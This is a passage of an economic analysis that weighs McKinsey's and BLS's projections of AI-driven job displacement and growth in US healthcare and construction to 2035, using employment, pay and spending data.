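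However, this argument does not support McKinsey's base case. If organizations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, employers will probably automate much less than half of all work hours by 2035. They would remove fewer than 36 million jobs, fewer than 11 million people would have to change occupations, and the decade would look more like the BLS projection. McKinsey's forecast falls between these two views. It holds only if employers adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, but slowly enough for new demand to keep up.

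The pace will also differ between kinds of work. The utility that uses AI agents to answer calls had few of the hospital's problems, since a wrong answer about a bill is easy to correct. Customer service and clerical jobs could shrink within a few years while most of the economy adapts slowly. National unemployment might then rise very little, even if people in those occupations experience something close to what Amodei describes.

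### How McKinsey's earlier projections turned out

In *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017), McKinsey projected that automation could displace 39 million to 73 million US jobs by 2030, and that 16 million to 54 million workers might have to change occupation. It expected growth to create enough new work for them.

BLS counted 158.3 million jobs in 2017 and 170.0 million in 2024, despite a loss of more than 9 million in 2020. This growth fits McKinsey's expectation that new jobs would make up for lost ones, but it is equally consistent with automation having removed hardly any jobs. Nobody can check the 39 million figure directly, because statistical agencies don't count the jobs that would have existed without automation. The range for workers changing occupation is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

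In *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), McKinsey projected 12 million changes of occupation between 2022 and 2030, or 1.5 million a year. It now projects 11 million over ten years, or 1.1 million a year, a slower rate even though AI has improved faster than most people predicted. The 2023 study also counted 8.6 million occupational shifts from 2019 to 2022. McKinsey may define these shifts differently, and many people made them during the pandemic to get better pay. Still, they make it harder to see 11 million changes in a decade as the largest workforce transformation in US history.

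The 2023 study also projected changes for particular occupations, which BLS's annual survey of employers makes it possible to check.

| Occupation | McKinsey's projection for 2022–30 | BLS count, May 2022 | BLS count, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 830,000 fewer | 3.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Cashiers | 630,000 fewer | 3.3 million | 3.1 million |
| Home health and personal care aides | Growth, as part of 3.5 million more health aides, technicians and wellness workers | 3.5 million | 4.0 million |

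Cashier jobs declined at almost exactly the projected pace, with about a quarter of the loss in a quarter of the time. The number of care aides grew quickly. Retail sales jobs were projected to fall but rose. Two years is a short test, and BLS combines three years of survey responses in each count, so the figures partly reflect the recovery from the pandemic. Still, the projection did worst on the job that depends most on customers' habits. Self-checkout was already replacing cashiers in 2022, whereas the projected loss of sales staff depended on shoppers moving online faster than they did.

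McKinsey's 2023 projection of clerical job losses now looks too high. It expected demand for clerks to fall by 1.6 million jobs by 2030. BLS expects all of office and administrative support, which had nearly 19 million jobs in 2025, to lose fewer than 800,000 by 2035. If AI agents spread through offices as quickly as McKinsey now assumes, BLS will have to raise its estimate of the losses.

### How accurate BLS has been

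BLS has published projections for decades, and its totals have often missed by several million.

| Year of projection | What BLS projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Labor force growth of 0.2% a year from 2015 to 2025 | 0.8% a year |
| 2007 | About 166 million jobs in 2016 | About 156 million |
| 2017 | 167.6 million jobs in 2026 | 170.3 million by 2025 |
| 2022 | A labor force of 168.9 million in 2031 | 170.8 million by 2025 |

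The 2007 projection was off by 10 million jobs over a decade, twice the net gain McKinsey projects, because of the deep recession that began that December. BLS does not try to predict recessions, and McKinsey does not seem to in its base case, judging by its stated assumptions.

The 2001 projection is the most relevant to McKinsey's claim about fewer workers. BLS's *Slower growth in labor force expected in next 25 years* (2001) attributed the expected slowdown to the retirement of the baby boomers, the large generation born between 1946 and 1964. The boomers did retire, but the labor force grew by 13.7 million between 2015 and 2025, not the roughly 3 million that the projected 0.2 percent a year would have added. One reason is that the share of people aged 25 to 54 who worked rose from 80.9 percent in 2015 to 83.6 percent in 2025. Immigration also helped. Baker's *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer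 Workers, Less Growth* credits immigrants with 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs added between 2014 and 2024.

Earlier, BLS had erred in the other direction by expecting too much growth, 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2015. The two errors largely cancelled, so the rates it published in 2001 would have put the 2025 labor force within about 2 percent of its actual size. Forecasters can evidently get the size of the workforce roughly right after 25 years and still be badly wrong about its growth over a single decade, the span of McKinsey's projected net job gain.

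BLS raised its projected ten-year job gain from 5.2 million to 5.9 million between its 2025 and 2026 editions, a change equal to about a seventh of McKinsey's projected net gain. The agency advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of its projected changes than to exact values, which is sensible advice for McKinsey's study too.

The large misses came mainly from a recession, immigration and changes in who chose to work, rather than from sudden advances in technology. BLS says technology tends to change occupations gradually, and cites a July 2022 article by Michael Handel on employment in occupations that others had considered at risk from automation. The article appeared four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

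## Healthcare: what drives the projected growth and what hiring data show

Both McKinsey and BLS expect healthcare to grow. BLS projects that private employers in healthcare and social assistance will add more than 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 9.5 percent. That would be about 37 percent of all new US jobs. The sector includes home care agencies and child care centers as well as hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. In the previous edition of its projections, BLS expected the sector to grow by 8.4 percent, or roughly 2.0 million jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

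The number of these jobs will depend on how many people need care, whether someone pays for it, and whether enough people accept the work at the wages offered.

### Why demand should rise

Most of the new demand comes from aging. The oldest baby boomers turned 80 in 2026, and the youngest will turn 71 in 2035. Until now, most boomers have been young enough to look after themselves. By 2035, those born in 1955 or earlier will have reached 80, an age at which people often need help with washing, dressing and taking medicine.

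A rough calculation suggests that aging explains most of the growth BLS projects. At the rate CBO expects, the number of people aged 65 or older will rise by about 17 percent over a decade, while the population under 65 will hardly grow. If older people receive between a third and a half of all care today, and people of every age keep using as much care as they do now, demand will rise by 6 to 9 percent. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the calculation treats everyone 65 or older alike. BLS also cites the spread of chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which affect many younger people too.

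Higher incomes should add to this, though less predictably. Richard Florida, an urbanist who had no part in the McKinsey study, told Gioino that displaced service workers are likely to find jobs in "wellness", such as fitness, dermatology and Pilates. Customers pay for much of that themselves, so demand depends on the broad rise in living standards that McKinsey assumes, and in a recession households can give up Pilates much more easily than a parent's home aide.

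Demand for care raises demand for workers only where machines can't do the job. Yee and colleagues sorted occupations by how far people, AI agents or robots could do the work, and classed many healthcare jobs as largely human-led, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). An aide who helps a patient out of bed has to judge the patient's balance, take some of their weight and keep them calm, often in a cramped bedroom not designed for robots.

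McKinsey's 2023 study estimated that by 2030 automation would do 18 percent of health professionals' work and 20 percent of the work of health aides, technicians and wellness workers. Its estimate for the whole economy was up to 30 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How much healthcare jobs will be automated by AI*. McKinsey has since raised its whole-economy figure to more than half, so these estimates are too low to use as forecasts for 2035.

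### The new jobs and their pay

Home health and personal care aides will gain 847,300 jobs by 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is one in seven of the jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the economy to add. Registered nurses are also among the occupations with the largest gains. Nurse practitioners, who have graduate training and can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs, are the fastest-growing occupation, at 41 percent, according to BLS' *Fastest growing occupations*.

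| Occupation | Jobs added, 2025–35 | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 847,300 | $34,900 (2024) |
| Medical and health services managers | 155,100 | About $123,000 (2025) |
| Nurse practitioners | 137,800 | $132,300 (2025) |

The pay figure for aides comes from an earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* and was about 70 percent of the 2024 median of $49,500 for all occupations. Healthcare practitioners and technicians, a group that includes doctors and registered nurses, had median pay of $86,530 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, according to the bureau.

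There would be about six new aides for every new nurse practitioner. But at each occupation's median pay, the 293,000 new managers and nurse practitioners would together earn more than the 847,000 new aides.

The BLS classification puts health managers in the management group, not in either of the healthcare groups. Some of the growth McKinsey expects in management is therefore probably growth in healthcare too, and cuts in healthcare funding would affect jobs in both management and healthcare.

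Kutcher and Catlin put 92 percent of healthcare support jobs in the bottom two wage quintiles, while the McKinsey study puts about 60 percent of growing employment in the top two. The 60 percent is an average over all growing occupations, and healthcare probably lowers it, based on BLS's figures. BLS expects the two healthcare groups to add about 1.9 million jobs, almost a third of all new jobs, and aides account for more than 40 percent of that 1.9 million. Even if all the other new healthcare jobs were in the top two quintiles, they would make up less than 60 percent of new healthcare jobs.

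McKinsey may expect a better-paid mix of healthcare jobs than BLS does, or its 60 percent may include existing jobs in growing occupations as well as new ones. BLS expects lower-paid support jobs to grow by 13.3 percent and practitioner and technical jobs by 8.0 percent, so existing healthcare jobs pay better on the whole than the new ones will. Either way, growth in healthcare and good pay in growing occupations don't mean that the healthcare job a displaced cashier could most easily get pays well.

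Such a cashier would at least find plenty of vacancies. BLS projects about 1.9 million openings a year in healthcare occupations. Growth accounts for about a tenth of them, and the rest arise because people retire or leave for a different kind of work. Healthcare employers would therefore need to hire on a large scale even if the projected growth never came.

### How fast employers are hiring

Healthcare and social assistance added about 713,000 jobs in 2025, according to early estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while total US payroll employment rose by about 585,000. Employment in all other sectors combined fell by nearly 130,000.

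Health care and social assistance accounted for 519,000 of the 885,000 jobs added in the year to October 2026, or 59 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Health care alone added 377,000, or 43 percent of the total, though it employs about 12 percent of workers on US payrolls.

Healthcare's share of national job growth can change a lot even when healthcare hiring does not. In the year to September 2026, the share was about 64 percent. That period includes October 2025, when government employment fell by 153,000, mostly in federal agencies. Moving the window forward by one month removes this loss from the total and cuts healthcare's share by about 20 percentage points. The number of jobs added is therefore a better guide to the sector's strength than its share.

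By that measure, hiring has slowed considerably.

| Period | Average monthly job gain in healthcare and social assistance |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 66,000 |
| July–October 2025 | 55,000 |
| November 2025–July 2026 | 46,000 |
| August–October 2026 | 35,000 |
| Average needed to match the BLS projection for 2025–35 | 18,000 |

The first two rows use estimates that BLS has since revised, which may account for a small part of the decline. Growth slowed further in November 2026, when health care added 17,000 jobs, down from almost 42,000 in October and an average of about 30,000 a month over the past year, according to Vaidya's *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy* (2026). The economy as a whole lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

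Health care lost 32,900 jobs in February 2026 but gained 80,400 in March, according to the *HSEI Labor Brief August 2026* (2026) from Altarum, a health research organization. One month of losses is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and this one looks more like a temporary interruption, such as a strike, than a change in the need for nurses. But the decline in the table has continued for almost two years, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

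The slowdown is consistent with the BLS projection, which assumes an even larger slowdown. Employment in the sector grew by 2.2 percent in the year to October 2026, and BLS expects average growth of only about 0.9 percent a year through 2035, so growth could fall by half and still roughly match the projection.

McKinsey's earlier estimate looks more doubtful. In a 2023 study, McKinsey estimated that the country would need 2 million more health professionals and 3.5 million more health aides, technicians and wellness workers by 2030, according to HealthExec's *5 reasons healthcare will withstand the onslaught of ‘occupational shift’*. That is about 57,000 a month over the eight years from 2022. Employers were hiring faster than that in early 2025 but have since fallen well below that pace. The comparison is imperfect because some wellness workers have jobs outside the sector and McKinsey's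 figure is for labor demand, not employment.

Much of the recent growth has been in care work rather than medicine. Home health care services added 80,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Individual and family services, an industry that includes agencies for older and disabled people, added 149,000. These two industries employ less than a quarter of the sector's workers but accounted for 44 percent of its job growth and about a quarter of all US job growth. Hospitals added 126,000 jobs, and doctors' offices added 29,000.

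BLS expects this pattern to continue. It projects 625,400 new jobs in services for the elderly and people with disabilities, more than in any other detailed industry, partly because more people will receive care at home.

### Who pays for the care

An 84-year-old woman might need 20 hours of help at home each week. At the 2024 median wage for aides, about $17 an hour, her care would cost more than $17,000 a year in wages alone. If she can't afford that and a public program pays for only 10 hours a week, the agency needs a worker for only those 10 hours. Her daughter may provide the rest without pay, or the woman may go without it.

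Employers hire only for work that someone will pay for, so if a person needs 20 hours of care and funding covers only 10, the labor demand is 10 hours. Governments, insurers and families therefore decide how much of the need becomes employment.

Cuts to public insurance begin to take effect in January 2027. The main change is that Medicaid, the federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, will require many adults under 65 to show that they work, study or volunteer. Some will lose coverage, including people who meet the requirement but don't complete the paperwork. They will see doctors less even though they get sick as often as before, and hospitals will have to treat more patients who cannot pay.

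The work requirement doesn't apply to older people, so its effect on their care is indirect. Medicaid pays for a large part of the country's long-term care. States must cover nursing homes for people who qualify, but much of the home care they pay for is optional. A state that is short of money can approve fewer hours of home care or let its waiting list grow. Either would slow job growth among home health and personal care aides, the occupation that BLS expects to add the most jobs.

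If funding cuts left the sector with just 4 percent fewer jobs in 2035 than it would otherwise have had, the loss would be about 1 million jobs. That is nearly half the growth BLS projects for healthcare and social assistance, and a fifth of the net gain McKinsey projects for the whole economy. Some of the money saved would support jobs elsewhere, so the national loss would be smaller. Hiring slowed before the new rules took effect, so the rules can't have directly caused the slowdown, although hospitals that expect to lose revenue may already have become more cautious.

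### Who will do the work

Average hourly earnings in private education and health services rose by only 2.0 percent in the year to October 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for all private employers. Part of the difference may come from the growing number of low-paid aides, who bring down the average, and the figure includes private schools and colleges. Still, the slower growth is hard to reconcile with a shortage of workers being the main problem, because employers would then be bidding up pay.

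However, unemployment in October was lower among education and health workers (3.0 percent) than overall (3.9 percent), before seasonal adjustment. One possible explanation for both facts is that public programs set much of the price of care. A home care agency with too few aides can't raise wages much if Medicaid pays it the same rate as before, so it turns clients away.

Better pay would attract more people, but a 20 percent raise for the country's about 4 million aides would cost about $28 billion a year in wages if all of them worked full time. They would still earn well below the national median.

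Immigration rules affect the same jobs, because immigrants do a large share of home care. If fewer immigrants arrive, fewer people will be available to help the same number of 85-year-olds who need it.

The main constraint on the supply of clinical staff is training time and capacity. A doctor needs four years of medical school and at least three years of residency, so anyone finishing by 2035 has to start by 2028. Nurse practitioners can qualify sooner, but they usually train first as registered nurses, so each of the 137,800 additional nurse practitioners is likely to leave a nursing job for someone else to fill. Nursing schools can't expand quickly because every student needs supervised practice with patients, and experienced nurses can often earn more in a hospital than by teaching.

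AI could relieve some of these shortages. Doctors and nurses spend many hours on notes, orders and insurance forms, and software can take over much of this work. If it saved nurses a tenth of their time, 100 nurses could do what previously took about 111. A hospital with 100 nurses and 11 vacancies might then stop advertising the vacancies, which would reduce demand for labor without any nurse losing a job.

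AI used in diagnosis could increase or reduce the amount of healthcare work. Reading scans faster reduces the work per scan, but if AI also finds more tumors, patients will need more biopsies, operations and follow-up visits. The number of radiologists has kept growing, which is encouraging, but that growth depended on hospitals being able to bill for the extra scans.

McKinsey's figures allow a rough estimate of how much healthcare job growth automation could offset. McKinsey expects employers across the economy to cut about 38 percent of the hours that machines take over. If healthcare employers did the same, automating 18 percent of health professionals' work would reduce demand for them by about 7 percent, almost as much as the 8.0 percent growth BLS projects for practitioners and technicians. For aides and other support staff, the reduction would be about 8 percent, against projected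 growth of 13.3 percent. Healthcare employers may well keep more of the freed hours than most, because mistakes are dangerous and many patients already wait for care. Still, based on these figures, AI seems to threaten growth in the better-paid clinical jobs more than in the low-paid care jobs.

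## Construction: how far the projected growth depends on the AI building boom

McKinsey also expects strong growth in construction. Demand for construction is harder to forecast than demand for healthcare, because companies can postpone building projects in a way that people in their eighties can't postpone needing help.

BLS projects that construction will add 410,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 5.0 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the whole economy. Those jobs would make up only about 7 percent of all new jobs and number less than a fifth of those added in healthcare and social assistance. Ramírez and colleagues name construction in their summary but give no number of jobs, so the BLS figure is easier to test.

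### Where the demand comes from

McKinsey expects the AI boom and the renewal of infrastructure to create work in the "physical economy". The AI boom requires data centers to house AI companies' computers and a great deal of electricity to run them. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that data centers' demand for power will rise from 47 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 176 gigawatts by 2035. Most of the jobs are in building the necessary power plants, lines and substations. Utilities, which run the equipment afterward, are the fastest-growing sector in the BLS projection, at 9.8 percent, but add only 58,800 jobs.

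Much of the money for infrastructure comes from the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021. McKinsey's *Closing labor gaps to revitalize US infrastructure* estimated that the law's $550 billion could create 3.2 million jobs in nonresidential construction and its suppliers. McKinsey's *Will a labor crunch derail plans to upgrade US infrastructure?* puts the peak at more than 300,000 jobs in 2027 and 2028. The two estimates are consistent if the larger one counts each job once for every year it lasts. In the peak year, only about 160,000 of roughly 345,000 jobs (46 percent) would be with construction contractors, and most of the rest would be in making and distributing materials.

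That peak comes seven years before 2035, so infrastructure will add to demand in 2035 only if governments pay for more of it. In October 2026, contractors already listed delays in federal highway funding among their risks, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026).

Housing is a larger source of work than either. It accounts for 39 percent of construction spending, although McKinsey doesn't list it separately among its sources of demand.

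Retirement creates many openings but no net growth. Construction Owners reports that Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, expects the industry to need 456,000 new workers in 2027 and attributes most of the need in 2026 to retirements. Deloitte separately estimates that essential jobs across several infrastructure sectors could require 6.1 million workers over a decade, 5.25 million of them to replace people who retire. McKinsey's 41 million new jobs don't include these replacement openings, though a displaced warehouse worker can apply for them just as easily.

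### Spending and jobs since 2024

Total construction spending has fallen during the data center boom. The Census Bureau (2026) reports that private spending fell 2.9 percent between 2024 and 2025, to $1,647.5 billion, and that housing spending fell 2.6 percent. It also reports that private and public spending together were 2.9 percent lower in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so actual building fell by more.

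Spending on data center construction, by contrast, rose to an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 94 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). The figure covers the buildings, which Axios (2026) describes as "shells", but not the servers and chips inside them.

The table puts this in proportion. The figures for power and manufacturing come from the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

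| Type of construction | Annual rate of spending in 2026 | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| All construction | $2,186 billion (September) | Down 2.7% over the year |
| Private housing | $849 billion (September) | Down 5.5% in one month |
| Power | $182 billion (July) | Private part up 6.5% over the year |
| Manufacturing | $170 billion (July) | Down 22% over the year |
| Highways | $149 billion (September) | Almost unchanged in one month |
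| Data centers | $105 billion (October) | Up 94% over the year |

Data centers make up just under 5 percent of the total. The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (2026) put their share at 2.3 percent in April, but the Census Bureau seems to have revised the early 2026 figures upward since then. The gain of about $51 billion over the year is large, but housing lost almost as much in September alone, with both measured at annual rates.

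Construction employment has held up better than spending. The industry added 124,000 jobs (1.5 percent) in the year to October 2026, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). That was about 14 percent of all US job growth and three times the average annual gain in the BLS projection. In October, the industry lost 3,000 jobs. Nonresidential construction gained 13,300, so residential construction must have lost about 16,000.

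ABC estimates that each additional $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 jobs. By that ratio, the extra $51 billion for data centers supported about 176,000 jobs, more than the whole industry added. The ratio is an average for all construction and may not fit data centers well, but it suggests that the rest of the industry lost jobs. Other evidence supports this. The Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) reports that only half of metropolitan areas gained construction jobs over that period. Obando's *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026) reports that contractors' backlog fell that month and that ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, attributed the drop to worse prospects among the 88 percent of contractors without a data center contract.

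At October's rate of spending, data centers would support about 363,000 construction jobs. If that work disappeared and nothing replaced it, the loss would equal nearly nine-tenths of the jobs BLS expects the construction industry to gain by 2035, but only about 7 percent of the net gain of 5 million jobs McKinsey projects nationally.

Whether other construction would replace data centers after the boom depends partly on why it is weak now. The annual rate of other private construction spending fell by about $88 billion in the year to August 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) notes that the figures don't show whether data centers caused the decline. Data center developers may be outbidding other builders for electricians, materials and loans. If so, the end of the boom would make factories and apartments cheaper to build,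 and many of the workers would move to those projects. But if other construction is weak because of high interest rates or a lack of customers, the workers would not have those projects to move to.

Weak demand probably explains at least part of the decline in manufacturing construction. KPMG dates the decline to about two years ago, well before data center spending took off in the summer of 2026. Manufacturing had been the largest category of nonresidential construction for years, and its spending then fell by more than a fifth in 12 months, which shows how quickly a building boom can end.

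### One data center, from groundbreaking to operation

The 19 data center projects that broke ground in December 2025 were worth $12.5 billion in total, or about $660 million each, according to the construction data company ConstructConnect (2026). By ABC's ratio, a project of that size provides about 2,300 years of work. If it takes two years to build, it would employ an average of about 1,100 workers at any time.

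The number of workers on a data center construction site changes from month to month. A small crew clears the land and lays foundations, and others put up the steel and the walls. Electricians and pipefitters arrive in large numbers to install power and cooling, and the site may have 1,500 workers at its busiest. The crews then leave one trade at a time. A finished data center has 50 to 300 permanent jobs, depending on its size, according to the labor market data company Chmura.

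Suppose this data center employs 150 permanent staff. To keep the 1,100 builders working for a decade, a new project has to start each time one finishes. After ten years they have completed five data centers, which together employ 750 permanent staff. If nobody orders a sixth, the builders need other work, but the permanent jobs remain.

Construction employment depends on how much companies are building at the time, while permanent employment depends on how much they have already built. A projection for 2035 therefore counts only the builders working that year. Construction employment grows only if companies build more each year than the year before. If they build the same amount every year, it stays flat, even as the number of data centers rises.

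Permanent jobs at data centers accumulate slowly. BLS expects the industry that includes data center operators to add only 120,400 jobs over the decade, an increase of 25.1 percent.

### Which trades are short of workers, and what they pay

The most serious shortages are in the skilled trades. The think tank ITIF (2026), summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the industry was short of roughly 439,000 workers in November 2025, mostly in skilled positions such as electricians and pipe layers. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has put the shortage at nearly half a million, according to Fortune (2026). Power companies compete for some of the same people, including line workers and technicians.

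These totals are less reliable than they look. The 439,000 figure matches ABC's forecast of how many workers the industry would need to attract in 2025, which is not a count of unfilled jobs. Trade associations also have reason to emphasize shortages, since their members benefit from public spending on training. The AI boom did not create the shortages either. Soon after the infrastructure law passed, McKinsey counted roughly 440,000 construction openings in a single month, a record at the time.

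Pay is better evidence of whether workers are scarce. Hourly wages in construction rose 4.3 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). The increase for all private employers was about 3 percent. Unlike healthcare employers, construction employers are raising pay to compete for workers, as one would expect if workers are scarce.

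The median electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, according to BLS, about a quarter more than the median for all occupations. ITIF reports that data center work pays up to 30 percent more than typical construction work, and the full 30 percent would raise that electrician's pay to about $81,000. With overtime, some workers on these sites make more than $100,000.

Part of that premium pays for conditions that many people would refuse, such as long shifts and months away from home. The premium may also be temporary. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032, when the boom may be over. Electricians could also use the same training to wire hospitals or replace the many colleagues who will retire, though probably for less money.

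### Whether the boom can last until 2035

KPMG reports that the largest cloud computing companies planned to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. Most of that money is for chips and other equipment, and some of it goes abroad. Spending on the buildings themselves was running at only $75 billion a year in July. Applying ABC's ratio to the full $800 billion would therefore be a mistake, as it would give about 2.8 million jobs, a third of the construction workforce.

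Five technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. But a building leased for 30 years provides only about two years of work for the people who build it. McKinsey's own projection of data center investment, nearly $7 trillion worldwide, runs only to 2030.

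The companies also depend increasingly on borrowed money. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. It is circular partly because suppliers invest in their own customers, so trouble at one company can spread to others. Investors have also become more nervous. An index of chip company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

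Construction responds late to companies' investment decisions, so record spending in October doesn't show that the industry is unaffected by such losses. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026), traces the surge in late 2024 and 2025 to commitments that companies made in 2023 and early 2024. With a similar delay, if companies cut their plans in response to the share prices of autumn 2026, the effect might not be visible on building sites until late 2027.

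Local opposition is another obstacle. On November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one. The effect on total construction is hard to judge, because a developer who loses in one town can often build in another. But if many towns refuse, companies will have to accept sites with worse power connections or longer waits.

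The best argument that the work will last is the amount of other building the country has planned. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* puts the backlog of announced projects, including electricity grids, chip factories and transport, at close to a decade of work for the current workforce. If that is right, electricians who finish a data center in 2030 could go straight to a substation. But the announcements are not binding, and PwC, a consulting firm, sells advice on large projects. ABC's measure of the work that contractors have lined up fell in October.

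Data center spending could fall by half from its October 2026 rate and still be about where it was in October 2025. That would be painful for the industry, but it would leave the 2035 total no lower than in 2025. For data centers to contribute much to the growth McKinsey projects over the whole decade, companies would have to sustain roughly the present pace for nine more years. Deloitte's estimate of power demand, which implies adding an average of about 13 gigawatts a year, suggests this is possible. A steady pace is more plausible than continued rapid growth, and it would mean that most of the new construction jobs from data centers already exist.

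### Housing, interest rates and immigration

A change in housing construction could outweigh a change in data center construction. A 10 percent fall in housing construction would cut spending by about $85 billion a year, equal to four-fifths of what companies spend on data center buildings.

Interest rates have a large effect on homebuilding because most people borrow to buy a home. On a 30-year loan of $400,000, the monthly payment is about $2,150 at an interest rate of 5 percent and about $2,660 at 7 percent. Some buyers can't afford the extra $500, so builders start fewer houses. McKinsey warned in its article on labor gaps that higher rates could bring housing investment "to a stop". Cloud companies are less sensitive to rates because they expect large returns, but they are becoming more sensitive as their debts grow.

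Immigration affects both supply and demand in construction. Immigrants hold roughly a quarter of construction jobs, so low immigration and deportations leave contractors with fewer workers. Axios' *BlackRock's new AI warning* (2026) reports that in January 2026, US immigration agents targeted construction workers on their way to a Meta data center in Louisiana. It also reports that the investment company BlackRock expects retirements and rising demand to keep pushing wages up.

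Fewer immigrants also means fewer households needing homes. If immigration stayed low, builders would need to build fewer homes overall, though they would still replace old houses and build for people who move between regions. Contractors could then face a shortage of electricians in some places while framing crews elsewhere had too little work.

### What robots and prefabrication can do

Construction is hard to automate because every site is different and changes every day. A robot in a car factory stays in one place while identical parts come to it, but a robot on a building site has to cross mud and cables to reach a newly built wall. Contractors can already buy robots that print a floor plan on concrete, drill holes in ceilings or tie reinforcing bars. Each does one task, and people still have to move it, set it up and do the rest of the work. Humanoid robots might handle a wider range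 of tasks, but they were still too expensive in 2025.

Prefabrication has gone further, especially for data centers, where the halls are much alike. Factory workers assemble racks of pipes and electrical equipment, and a crew on the site bolts them into place. The construction consultancy Linesight (2025) cites a 2019 McKinsey study that found modular construction could shorten projects by 20 to 50 percent. The labor saved is not the same share, because part of the time saved comes from doing two stages at once, as when factory workers build the pipe racks while the site crew pours the foundations.

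The construction industry employs about 8.3 million people, and BLS projects only 5 percent growth, so even a modest reduction in the labor needed would matter. If prefabrication and better tools let 100 workers do what now takes 105, beyond whatever improvement BLS has already assumed, they would cancel that growth. Some of the work would move to factories, where conditions suit robots better than on a building site. BLS expects all of US manufacturing to add just 72,100 jobs by 2035.

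## The shrinking occupations, and the routes out of them

McKinsey expects the largest losses in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. Most of the shrinking jobs pay less than average, and most of the people who lose them would need substantial retraining to move into a growing occupation.

### Why these groups shrink

By 2035, machines could take over about 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support, compared with about 55 percent across the economy. A clerk who enters invoices or books meetings works with information that is already digital, follows set rules and produces a result that someone else can check in seconds. McKinsey expects employers to cut hours where work meets these conditions.

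If employers cut 38 percent of the automated hours, as McKinsey's figures imply for the whole economy, demand for office staff would fall by about 30 percent before counting any new demand. That is more than 5 million of the group's nearly 19 million jobs. Employers would probably cut a larger share of the automated hours in office work, because clerical work is so standardized. BLS expects the group to shrink by only 4 percent. New demand for clerical work could close some of the gap between the two estimates, but is unlikely to close all of it.

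Job losses in warehouses and kitchens depend more on robots, and EconoTimes notes that the need for capital and infrastructure may slow their adoption. Low pay in these jobs also slows adoption. Clerical job losses could therefore come years earlier, through software that offices already own.

Demand for postal mail sorters and processors is projected to fall by more than half, one of the steepest declines of any occupation. Some of that would happen without AI, because people send fewer letters. Black workers hold 37 percent of these jobs, about three times their share of the workforce, and Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand-packing jobs. Gioino reports that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation, largely because they are concentrated in jobs like these.

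Pay makes a much bigger difference. More than 70 percent of declining employment is in the bottom two wage quintiles, so a job there is at least 3.5 times as likely to be among the declining ones as a job in the top three. McKinsey itself gives a larger ratio, estimating that people in lower-paid work are 7.6 times as likely to have to change occupation as people in higher-paid work. It is probably comparing groups nearer the two ends of the pay scale.

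### What payroll records show so far

The evidence so far suggests that AI is affecting a different group, people in their early twenties. In August 2025, a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Critics objected immediately, according to Fortune (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and tests many of the objections.

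They use monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample is a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees. They rank occupations by how much of the work a large language model could help with or do, divide the ranking into fifths, and track employment in each fifth from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so AI has not caused widespread job losses at these firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They have 89, or 19 percent fewer. This shortfall was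 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This hardly affects the total because young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs come to about 1 percent of all employment in the sample. The 11 million workers in McKinsey's projection are about 7 percent of employees.

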